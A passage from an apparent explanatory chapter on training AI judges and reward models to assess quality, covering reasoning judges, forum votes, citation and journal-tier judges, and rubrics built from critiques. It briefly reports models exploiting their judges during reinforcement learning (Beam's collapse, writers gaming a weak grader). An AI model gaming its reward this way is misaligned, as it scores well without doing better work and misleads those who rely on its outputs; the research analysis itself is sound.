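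*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) got much better results on such questions by having the judge solve the problem itself before it looked at the answers. For ordinary conversation, the judge wrote a rubric with a weight for each criterion. It first learned to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning by stronger models, then went through reinforcement learning with the same rewards of +1 and −1. One version averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for the same starting model fine-tuned on the same data to give only a verdict. The best version reached 91.8% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, where the previous best was 73%. This large improvement probably comes more from skill at mathematics than from a better sense of quality, since a judge that can solve the problem has less need of evaluative judgement.

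One of their examples also shows a weakness of the training signal. A user had asked about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage chose the answer whose list it rated as more comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer, which matched the label. One of its reasons was that loss of vision isn't typical of the disease, but retinal damage is a well-known complication and can cause loss of vision. RM-R1 therefore matched the label partly through a mistake, and a reward for matching the label would have been just as high if all its reasons had been sound.

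*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a second reward for giving the same reasons as people did, with more credit when those reasons come first. This requires a record of people's reasons as well as their choices. Other recent work tries to make judges reason at length less often. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) can give either a quick score or a reasoned verdict. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) makes five quick attempts and reasons at length only if too few agree.

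Developers have begun to use reasoning judges as reward models for work that no test can score. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained one on people's preferences between stories, then used it to train a story-writing model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to research ideas, using pairs of papers labelled by citations.

It isn't clear that reasoning makes a better judge in general. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that judges that write their verdicts handle unfamiliar data better than judges trained only to classify. But *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on a wide range of preferences, found that models giving a plain score did best. One of these top models picked the preferred answer in about 70% of pairs. Even the strongest model picked the best of four answers only 49% of the time, compared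 with 25% for guessing.

Whether a judge compares answers or scores them separately may matter as much as its reasoning. The main source of reward in training Beam, an open-weight language model, was a judge that writes out its verdicts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that comparing each new answer with a reference answer worked better than scoring it alone, because separate scores for a group of answers fell within about a quarter of the available range. Beam's developers still had to subtract a penalty for length, since the judge favoured long answers. An early version of their method collapsed when the model learned to exploit the judge.

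### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Hired raters are expensive, but people vote on each other's answers in online forums for free. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on specialised subjects. For each question, they took two answers and labelled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

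The researchers chose StackExchange after a smaller trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On a benchmark called RewardBench, a model trained on StackExchange votes was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on votes from the mathematics site scored 83.3%, although most of the benchmark has nothing to do with mathematics. Some of the qualities voters reward in a proof seem to matter in other kinds of answer too.

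As the models trained on more votes, they improved on some kinds of test but not on others.

| Kind of test | What the judge has to do | Effect of more votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | Reject a well-written answer that has a planted error or misses the question | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, code or science, or the one that follows instructions | Improvement on every test for the largest model, on a few for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
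| Subjective | Match the preferences of users, trained raters or GPT-4 | Little or no improvement at any size, and sometimes a decline |

The subjective tests are the closest to evaluative judgement, so the last row is disappointing. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in style partly explain the result. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose during training while the first stayed about the same, so the model was learning to rely less on length. If the raters behind a subjective test like long answers, a model that stops favouring them will score lower on it.

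When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the largest model did outperform the middle one on most of the subjective tests, but training on more votes still didn't help. The adjustment also made little difference on the test labelled by trained raters, where results had been just as flat. So length and formatting can't be the whole explanation. StackExchange voters' preferences may also differ from the raters' in other ways, in which case more votes would only teach the model more about what those voters prefer.

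The votes were more useful as preparation for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on about 7,000 pairs from trained raters, with and without training it on the forum votes first. Training on the votes first raised its agreement with users' preferences from 64.8% to 66.7%, and its accuracy on code from 60.8% to 69.3%. In reinforcement learning, a reward model first trained on forum votes raised another model's creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1. The gains from fine-tuning were usually smaller when the developer already had 800,000 good pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective questions depends more on finding better ways to record people's preferences than on collecting more votes.

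### Can a judge be better than its raters?

A model that learns from unreliable people can become more reliable than any of them. If each rater picks the better of two pitches 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters will be right 65% of the time, a vote of 21 about 83%, and a vote of 101 about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect for juries in 1785.

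Few datasets have 21 labels for the same pair, but a reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs. If people choose the better pitch 60% of the time across thousands of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60%. That requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the better pitch. A judge that always picks the higher score will then be right every time, although the people it learned from were wrong in 40% of cases. (It would still agree with only 60% of their individual choices, so a low agreement rate can hide a good judge.)

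In Stiennon and colleagues' study, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common verdict of three raters agreed 77% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been about 81%, so the raters probably shared some of them. But the researchers weren't a perfect standard either, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of summaries. The project usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Removing the less reliable raters, or the labels that raters had been unsure about, didn't make the reward model more accurate, which is what one would expect if training itself averages out much of the noise.

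Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that raters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of people who reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Suppose that, because of this habit, raters choose the better of two pitches only 40% of the time when the weaker one is more confident. A majority vote of 21 raters would then be right about 17% of the time, much less often than a single rater. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs would learn to score the weaker pitch 0.41 higher and would choose it every time.

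Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the raters rather than peculiar to a few. But either a shared standard or a shared bias would produce this result, and the raters had all worked from the same instructions.

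Forum votes are even less independent. Voters can usually see an answer's current score, so a few early votes may influence later ones, and a thousand votes may reflect far fewer than a thousand separate opinions.

Adding raters can correct a shared mistake only if the new raters have different habits. If management referees undervalue studies of why staff hide bad news, adding a hundred more of them would make the scores more consistent but still too low. Adding psychologists who don't undervalue these studies could raise the scores.

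## Can a model learn from citations and journal decisions which research is worth doing?

Few people who vote on forum answers could say which of two physics papers matters more. Researchers routinely record preferences of that kind when they cite some papers and ignore others, and prestigious journals do so when they accept or reject articles. Two studies from 2026 trained AI judges on these records. Tong and colleagues used citations, and Gong and colleagues used the standing of the journal that published each article.

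Both teams report that their best judge beat the strongest general-purpose models they tried. The lead was about one percentage point over the best of those models in the citation study, and 28 points over the average of 11 such models in the journal study. Much of the difference between these leads comes from the form of the question each team asked.

### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations one would expect it ever to collect:

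I(p) = lim Σ E[cₜ(p)], summing over t = 1 to N as N grows without limit

Here cₜ(p) is the number of citations that paper p receives in period t. A paper's total can be infinite, since people may cite it for ever, so the definition compares two papers by the difference between their running totals. If one paper gets ten citations a year for ever and another gets six, both totals are infinite, but the first paper ranks higher because its lead grows by four every year.

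Nobody can observe that quantity, so the training labels use citations to date. The team started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and labelled the more cited paper as preferred. The two counts had to differ by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count, so papers with 100 and 80 citations did not qualify as a pair. The revised version of the study has 720,341 pairs (the first had 696,758), and 83% of them come from physics.

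The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers and is prompted to pick the one with more citations. The prompt doesn't mention quality. The judge writes out its reasoning, then answers A or B. Training used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, with a reward of 1 for the right letter and 0 for the wrong one.

Researchers normally write an abstract after finishing the work, and it often gives the main result. The judge therefore learned from summaries of completed research. Judging these is easier than choosing between two pitches without data, as our editor must.

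### Why flipping a coin scores 25%

Language models often favour an option because of its position. Tong and colleagues therefore showed the judge every test pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a success only if the judge picked the more cited paper both times. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random each time will succeed on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first paper will score zero.

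This affects how to interpret the improvements. Suppose a judge can really tell, for half of all pairs, which paper has more citations. Its score then depends on how it answers the other half.

| What the judge does when it can't tell | Ordinary accuracy | Score when both orders must be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks whichever paper comes first | 75% | 50% |
| Flips a coin each time | 75% | 62.5% |
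| Sticks to an irrelevant preference, such as the longer title | 75% | 75% |

Training that replaced the first habit with the last would raise the score by 25 points without teaching the judge anything about research.

The main test had 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are two generations of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Before training | Trained on computer science pairs only | Trained on all pairs |
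| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3% | 55.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The smallest model began far below the coin-flipping score, so it must have been choosing mostly by position or failing to give a usable answer. If a model is right in both orders on a share s of the pairs, its ordinary accuracy lies between s and (1 + s)/2, because it can be right in at most one of the two orders on each remaining pair. The smallest model's ordinary accuracy was therefore at most 53% before training and at least 62% afterwards. It learned something about papers, but a large part of its 57-point gain probably came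 from answering more consistently when the order was switched.

The best judge's ordinary accuracy was between 70% and 85% before training and between 83% and 91% afterwards. These ranges overlap slightly, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

Larger models did better, and so did models trained on more pairs. Tong and colleagues found that each doubling of the data added a roughly constant amount to the score. But the two largest Qwen2.5 models did as well after training on only the computer science pairs, about a tenth of the total, as after training on all of them (third column). Most of what they learned from the pairs was therefore not specific to physics or mathematics.

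OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any training on the pairs. The best judge's lead of 1.1 points, or 11 pairs in 1,000, could easily be luck. In the first version of the study, the best judge scored 80.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.7%, but the test set was different, so the two leads aren't directly comparable. The trained judge is, however, small enough for many laboratories to run themselves. None of these scores covers close calls, because the more cited paper in every test pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

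### Newer papers, other fields and other measures

A judge might do well on old papers because its base model's training data included accounts of their success. Tong and colleagues checked this with 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all later than the papers used to train the judge. The best judge scored 83.1%, compared with 71.7% before training. Of these pairs, 194 were published from September to December, after the release of its base model, so memory of the papers can't explain its score on them. On those pairs it scored 81.4%, up from 69.6% before training.

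The citation counts for this test date from 22 July 2026, when the newest papers were about seven months old. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early citations, but not that it can predict long-term impact. The researchers acknowledge that some papers attract few citations at first and become influential much later.

Results were weaker in biology, which was absent from the training data. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, training raised the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%, or nine more pairs correct, and the smaller one's from 53.1% to 56.3%.

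The team also tested the citation-trained judge on peer review, using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference whose reviewers give numerical ratings. The best judge picked the higher-rated paper in 88.5% of 611 pairs, up from 76.8% before training. These pairs were easier than the choices editors usually face, because the researchers removed the papers whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, then paired papers from the top tenth of the remainder with papers from the bottom tenth.

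Another test used Altmetric scores, which track attention in places such as news sites, social media and policy documents. The best judge scored 86.3%, up from 78.1% before training. That is higher than its score on citations, which it was trained to predict. The two tests may not be equally hard, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that the judge learned what draws attention in general, and scientific importance is only one cause of attention.

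Two further tests checked whether the judge was only detecting well-known research groups or fashionable topics. One used 541 pairs in which both papers were by the same computer science academic and from the same quarter and subfield. The other used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were unusually similar in meaning. Training still raised the scores of both Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points. This is good evidence that the judge uses more than the broad topic and the laboratory's reputation, though two papers by one academic can still differ in how fashionable they are.

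### Rewarding ideas that the judge prefers

A judge that can compare papers can also serve as a reward model. Tong and colleagues gave a second model the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each paper, the model proposed eight follow-up studies, also as titles and abstracts. The smaller Qwen3 judge compared the proposals, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write the kind the judge preferred. That judge is public as OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*, so other developers can use it the same way.

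The team evaluated the trained proposers by having three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote on which of two proposals would receive more citations. The larger proposer beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time. On papers published after those used in training, it won 83.0% of the time.

Most of this improvement didn't depend on the citation data. When the researchers used an untrained Qwen3 model as the judge during training, the proposer still won 73.0% of the time. Two equally good models would each win 50%, so the untrained judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained.

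The trained proposer also won 61.0% of its contests against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. The same three models were the voters.

Nobody carried out any of the proposals. The team defends the voting method on the grounds that the three voters together picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of its benchmark pairs, but those were real papers, whose abstracts described completed work. The abstract of a proposal can include anything that makes it attractive, even results that the study would never produce. The team also used the same question, word for word, in training and evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write proposals that other models predict will be highly cited, but not that the proposals would make good projects.

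### Training a judge on journal tiers

Gong and colleagues came closer to the editor's situation by using pitches of 120 to 150 words with the results removed. According to the main description of the study, the pitches also left out the methods. But the instructions for writing them called for the methodological approach, and both published examples name a study design. One is an experiment on how recruiters view video gaming on a CV, and the other is a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

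Experts in each field sorted its journals into the four tiers described earlier, from exceptional to limited, and each pitch took its journal's tier. The team trained three small models separately for each of eight fields, on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches. Together, the models required about $80 in OpenAI fees and 72 hours on a single high-end processor. The tests used articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

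| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Every one of the 24 fine-tuned models beat its own untrained version, by 35 points on average.

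In management, the researchers also recruited 48 experts, who were current editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, who were mostly doctoral students and postdocs. The frontier models were 11 of the most capable general-purpose models as of March 2026.

| Judge of the 120 management pitches | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, average individual | 31.7% |
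| Experts, average individual | 36.2% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 59.2% |

The experts' majority votes exclude ties, leaving 89 pitches. A combination of two fine-tuned models scored 62.9% on the same 89, so the excluded pitches don't explain the gap. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, so a larger panel might have done better.

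A bigger problem is that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts rated how good the research idea was, but their answers were scored against the journal's tier. Gong and colleagues point out that a strong idea can end up in a modest journal because of poor execution, while excellent methods and writing can get a modest idea into a top one. An expert who correctly rated that idea as modest would be marked wrong. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples of what journals did, and nothing in that training rewarded distinguishing a good idea from a publishable one. Their lead is strong evidence that they predict journal tiers better than experts who rate ideas, but weaker evidence that they judge ideas better.

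The combined models and the experts also made different mistakes. Of the 89 pitches, the models were right and the experts wrong on 32, and the reverse was true on 13. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 77.5% of the pitches, but the study gives no method for knowing that.

### Putting pitches in order and putting them in tiers

Assigning work to the right tier requires knowing where a field sets the boundaries between tiers, as well as which work is better. Suppose a judge rates every pitch one tier too high on a four-tier scale, except those already in the top tier, which it rates correctly. It would get 25% of the labels right, no better than guessing, yet it would never place a worse pitch above a better one.

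The frontier models made similar mistakes. Six of the 11 never called a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 87% of the pitches the same label. The prompts described the four tiers but didn't mention that each contained a quarter of the pitches. They also included no sample pitches, because Gong and colleagues thought examples would introduce differences in writing and execution. Without an example of a "fair" pitch, a model had to guess how demanding that label was.

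When the team instead showed the models two management pitches from different tiers and asked them to choose, the picture changed.

| Model | Correct choices in 300 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | 84.3% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance at naming tiers, but it put about three pairs in four in the right order, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy by around 30 points on tiers and by only 8 on pairs. This suggests that the frontier models mostly lacked knowledge of the boundaries between tiers. They could already do much of the ordering, presumably because of pretraining and later general training. GPT-5.4's strong result on citation pairs is consistent with this.

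Gong and colleagues conclude instead that general progress in AI doesn't supply this kind of judgement and that a model needs a field's own record to acquire it. The results on tiers support this, but the results on pairs suggest that the record usefully refines an ability general-purpose models already have. The refinement is real, since the fine-tuned model also got 78.7% on the 150 hardest pairs, those from adjacent tiers.

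The human experts show a similar split. Their agreement on exact tiers was 0.05, barely above the 0 expected by chance. It was 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses, so they shared some sense of which pitches were better but disagreed about where one tier ended and the next began.

The boundaries between tiers also seem to be more specific to each field than the ordering of papers is. Models trained only on management averaged between 32% and 38% on the other seven fields' tiers, far below the 65% for models trained on those fields. In the citation study, by contrast, training on computer science pairs helped in every other field. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but one reason may be that a model choosing between two papers doesn't need to know what standard a field sets for each tier.

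An editor with room for only one of two pitches just needs to know which is better. Fine-tuning a model would help with that, though much less than you would expect from the headline figures.

### Quality or topic?

Turning a journal's articles into pitches removes the journal's name but not its subject. In psychology, where accuracy was highest, the limited tier includes *Ecopsychology*, the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could learn that pitches about childbirth usually belong in this bottom tier without learning what makes such research good. The exceptional tier includes *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review of Psychology*, which mainly publish reviews of existing research, so the type of article is another clue.

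In economics, the best model was right 97% of the time when it labelled a pitch "fair" and 91% of the time when it labelled one "limited". Those tiers contain many specialised journals, on subjects such as economic history, agriculture and the post-Soviet countries. The top two tiers share more of their subject matter, and the model was much worse at telling them apart. Its "exceptional" labels were right 64% of the time and its "strong" labels 48%.

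Gong and colleagues argue that surface clues do not explain their results, because untrained models would have detected the same clues and done better than chance. This argument is weak because an untrained model can identify a pitch as being about childbirth but cannot link that subject to one of the four labels without examples. The researchers set aside a prompt that named journal lists because frontier models given it matched pitches to journals by topic and style. A fine-tuned model could do the same without showing this in its output.

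They instead attribute the high score in psychology to the field's standardised way of presenting research. They flagged the review journals and some off-topic ones for separate checks. The topic explanation is also less convincing for management, because many journals in all four tiers publish research on people at work. Both of our editor's pitches are about people at work, so the broad subject wouldn't help a model choose between them. A fairer test would pair pitches on nearly the same subject from different tiers, as Tong and colleagues did with similar abstracts.

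### Confidence, shorter pitches and older decisions

A judge is more useful if its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. Gong and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen label. All 24 fine-tuned models were more confident on average when they were right. The difference ranged from about 7 percentage points in management to 24 in psychology. The experts' confidence hardly differed, averaging 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong.

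If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration error groups predictions by confidence, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Across the eight fields, this error averaged 9 percentage points for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1-nano and 63 for GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning. But the most accurate model in management was also the worst calibrated of all 24, with an error of 36 points, so an editor who chose a model by accuracy alone could end up with one whose stated confidence is unreliable.

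The researchers propose that the model handle the cases it is confident about and people handle the rest. Across all fields and models, the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time. In management, though, a tenth is only 12 pitches, and accuracy on the most confident quarter was only 73% to 80%. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Four fine-tuned management models gave the same label to 51 pitches, and 15 of those labels were wrong.

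To test whether the models depended on the wording and theoretical framing of the full pitches, the team also gave two management models statements of only 40 to 60 words. GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, still above the experts' majority vote on the full pitches. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so a small model can match a large one on familiar material while relying on clues that are much more easily lost. Even the large model's result doesn't rule out the topic explanation, because a short statement still gives the topic.

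Standards also change. A management model trained on 3,368 articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues infer that journals have become more selective while the signs of quality have stayed much the same. That fits the excess of "exceptional" predictions, but the older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the lower score. Either way, a journal that used such a model would have to retrain it regularly.

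### Answering directly or reasoning first

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train management judges to write out their reasoning before naming a tier. These judges scored 40.3%, while the four models fine-tuned to give only the tier scored 55.0% to 59.2%. The team thinks this is because evaluative judgement is largely tacit, so a model learns it better from examples than by constructing arguments. In a separate test on all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extensive reasoning and 32.3% without it.

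The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two methods started from different base models and the team tried reinforcement learning only in management. The reward may also have reduced accuracy. It gave 1 point for the correct tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided that the label matched the written reasoning. If a model gives a pitch a 40% chance of being exceptional, 35% of being strong and 25% of being fair, it would earn more on average by answering "strong" (0.545 points) than "exceptional" (0.505 points), even though "exceptional" is more likely to be correct.

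| Label the model gives | Expected reward |
| --- | --- |
| Exceptional | 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.505 |
| Strong | 0.35 + 0.3 × (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.545 |

The reward favours answering "strong", even though "exceptional" is more likely to be correct and the final test gives no credit for near misses. Fine-tuning on the label doesn't favour the middle rating in this way. The GPT-5.5 result isn't affected by this problem, but both of its scores are close to chance, and a model can't learn where a field's boundaries lie from extra reasoning.

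Tong and colleagues also trained their judge by reinforcement learning and had it reason before answering, and it did well. But they compared it with untrained models, not with a version fine-tuned to answer A or B directly, so direct training might have worked even better on citations. So far, the finding that reasoning hurts applies to one field, one labelling scheme and one reward.

### Citations or journal decisions?

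Gong and colleagues argue that citations are the wrong signal for judging untested ideas. Citations arrive late and partly reflect prestige, and reviewers can't see them when they have to decide. Gong and colleagues think a journal's tier directly reflects the decision to select a paper.

Tong and colleagues argue for using citations because they record the longer-term judgement of a whole research community and exist in huge numbers. Matching papers by field and date removes the crudest distortions. The tests on peer review and on papers by the same academic suggest that the remaining differences in citations don't merely reflect fame. Citations also give each paper its own score, so a brilliant article in an obscure journal can still count as a success, whereas the tier system classes everything in that journal as limited.

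Neither team's signal quite matches its argument. The journal editors made their decisions before there were any citations, but they had read a complete manuscript with its data and results. Using their decision to label a pitch treats a judgement of the finished article as a judgement of the idea. Citations have the same defect, and they also favour a particular kind of usefulness, since a review or a piece of software may collect far more of them than a discovery. Both records may also reflect their fields' reluctance to back unusual work.

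The choice between the two judges depends partly on the user. An editor who wants to know whether the bad-news pitch could become an article for a leading management journal would do better with a judge trained on tiers. A foundation that wants other researchers to build on the work might prefer one trained on citations.

Funding decisions would suit both purposes better, because a grant panel chooses among proposals before anyone has done the research, and its files include the ones it rejected. Gong and colleagues suggest trying their method on grants. They also note that agreement between grant reviewers is close to zero, so a model would need very many decisions to find a consistent standard in them, if there is one.

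## How is an expert's judgement drawn out of comments, edits and demonstrations?

Suppose our editor turns down the promotions pitch after a referee comments on the sentence predicting that people who work from home will wait longer for promotion. The referee writes, "People who choose to work from home may care less about promotion. Could you study a firm that decided at random who worked where?"

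The comment identifies the weak sentence, explains what is wrong with it and suggests a remedy, none of which the rejection contains. A model trained only on the journal's decisions would need many pitches with the flaw, and many without it, to connect the flaw with rejection. But the comment is about one pitch, so a developer who wants a model to judge new pitches has to derive general standards from comments like this.

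### Turning comments into a rubric

One way is to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging work. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tested whether a language model can work out a reviewer's criteria from comments in the margins of documents. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the comments on a set of training documents and writes a first rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes a few of the original comments as examples.
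2. The model receives a document with one passage marked. It uses the rubric to predict the reviewer's comment on that passage, and lists the criteria it used.
3. A judge model compares the prediction with the real comment and scores the match from 0 to 10. The wording can differ, but the concern and the level of detail should be the same.
4. The model revises the rubric after seeing each prediction, its score and the criteria behind it. It can add a criterion, split one that is too broad, or merge two that overlap.

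The researchers repeated the last three steps ten times and kept the rubric that made the best predictions on a separate set of documents.

One of their tasks used a single reviewer's comments on students' research proposals. The first rubric had five criteria and the final one had nine. Four of the nine are shortened below, with comments kept in the rubrics as examples.

| When the passage... | Ask the author to... | Example from the reviewer |
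| --- | --- | --- |
| states a fact or mentions existing studies without a source | add a citation | "Citation needed!" |
| names a theory without explaining it or connecting it to the study | explain the theory and its role | "I still don't know what the framework really is" |
| asks a very broad research question | narrow the question | "try and limit your scope significantly" |
| describes a method without enough detail or evidence that it is feasible | specify or justify the method | "Why 50?" (about the number of participants) |

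The bad-news pitch includes the sentence "Drawing on attribution theory, we ask how trust shapes communication at work." Using this rubric, the model would probably predict a comment that the question is too broad and that the pitch should explain what attribution theory predicts here. If the referee had actually written that staff may hide bad news from familiar managers too, so the study needs a comparison group, the predicted comment would get a low score. In the next round, the model might add a criterion about missing comparisons.

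Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the final one. Most of this improvement came from seven tasks in which a language model had written the comments by following an existing rubric. The average gain was about 2.4 points on those tasks and about 0.6 on the two tasks where people wrote the comments.

Real reviewers may not follow anything like a rubric. On the research proposals, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42. That test had 43 comments on three proposals, and scores varied enough between runs that the gain could be chance. One student wrote that a medical AI method would need a lot of computing power. The reviewer replied that it needed this only for training, not for use in a clinic, which might even be an advantage. The model's comment only approved of the student mentioning the constraint. Predicting the reviewer's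 reply required reasoning about the method itself, and general criteria help little with that.

The tests also didn't measure whether the model could use the rubric to predict where an expert would see a problem, which is part of the reviewer's job. Yoshida and colleagues always told the model which passage the reviewer had commented on.

### Using critiques to train a grader

A rubric is harder to get right when its scores are used as a reward, because a model in training may find ways to score well without doing better work. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this problem in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, for tasks where an expert can judge the work well but has time to judge only a small part of it. A weaker grader scores most of the work, and the expert occasionally supplies new critiques.

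The "expert" in their experiments was a stronger language model, not a person. Claude Opus 4.1 judged Qwen3-8B's short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments. In both cases the expert wrote a critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. The weaker grader was based on the same model as the writer.

Ye and Benton showed the expert model ten pieces of work, along with its own critiques and the weaker grader's. They asked it to find what the grader had missed or weighted wrongly, then write a rubric that would correct those errors. For the stories, they generated 20 rubrics at a time and used the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. They trained the writer until the expert's scores for new stories began to fall, a sign that the writer was exploiting the grader. Then they collected new critiques and repeated the process.

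They measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

(S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀)

S is the expert's average score for the trained model's work, S₀ is the model's score before training, and S_max is its score after training directly on the expert's own grades. The gap between S₀ and S_max was 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans, so recovering 35% of the gap for stories means an improvement of about 14 points.

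| Grader used in training | Stories | Experiment plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker grader with the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker grader with rubrics based on critiques | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weaker grader fine-tuned on full critiques | about 80% to 100% | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories but not with experiment plans, where Haiku was already a fairly good grader without them. New rubrics after the first round added little in either case. Fine-tuning on the critiques worked much better and needed 3 to 20 times fewer expert judgements than training directly on the expert's grades.

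The critiques were also more useful than the scores. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story grader on scores alone, the writer began to exploit it within 200 training steps every time. A grader that learned from critiques alone did as well as one that learned from the same number of critiques with scores. This makes sense, because a story might get 60 for a clichéd ending or for a plot that doesn't hold together, and only the critique shows which problem it had.

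All of this took a lot of expert time. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgements on stories, mostly to choose between rubrics and to check whether the writer was exploiting the grader. At 20 minutes each, a person would need 1,000 hours to make them. People's critiques may also be less consistent than a model's, so the percentages might not carry over to human experts.

### Learning to write criticism

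A judge that only gives scores can't tell an author what to change. Models can write criticism when asked, but it is often poor. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) gives the example of a story in which two people find a stray dog, advertise for its owner, never find the owner and keep the dog. A model complained that it was unclear why they would advertise if they ended up keeping the dog.

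Stahl and colleagues trained models to write better criticism of stories without giving them example critiques to imitate. They used 1,920 machine-written critiques that people had rated on three questions: whether the critique identified the story's biggest problem, whether it was specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. For each question, they trained a separate reward model to predict the answer. During reinforcement learning, a model wrote eight critiques of the same story, and the reward for each critique was the average of the three reward models' scores.

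Five people with writing or editing experience then rated critiques from four models on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemma is a small open-weight model from Google.

| Model | Finds the biggest problem | Specific to the story | Would improve the story | Constructive overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma before this training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
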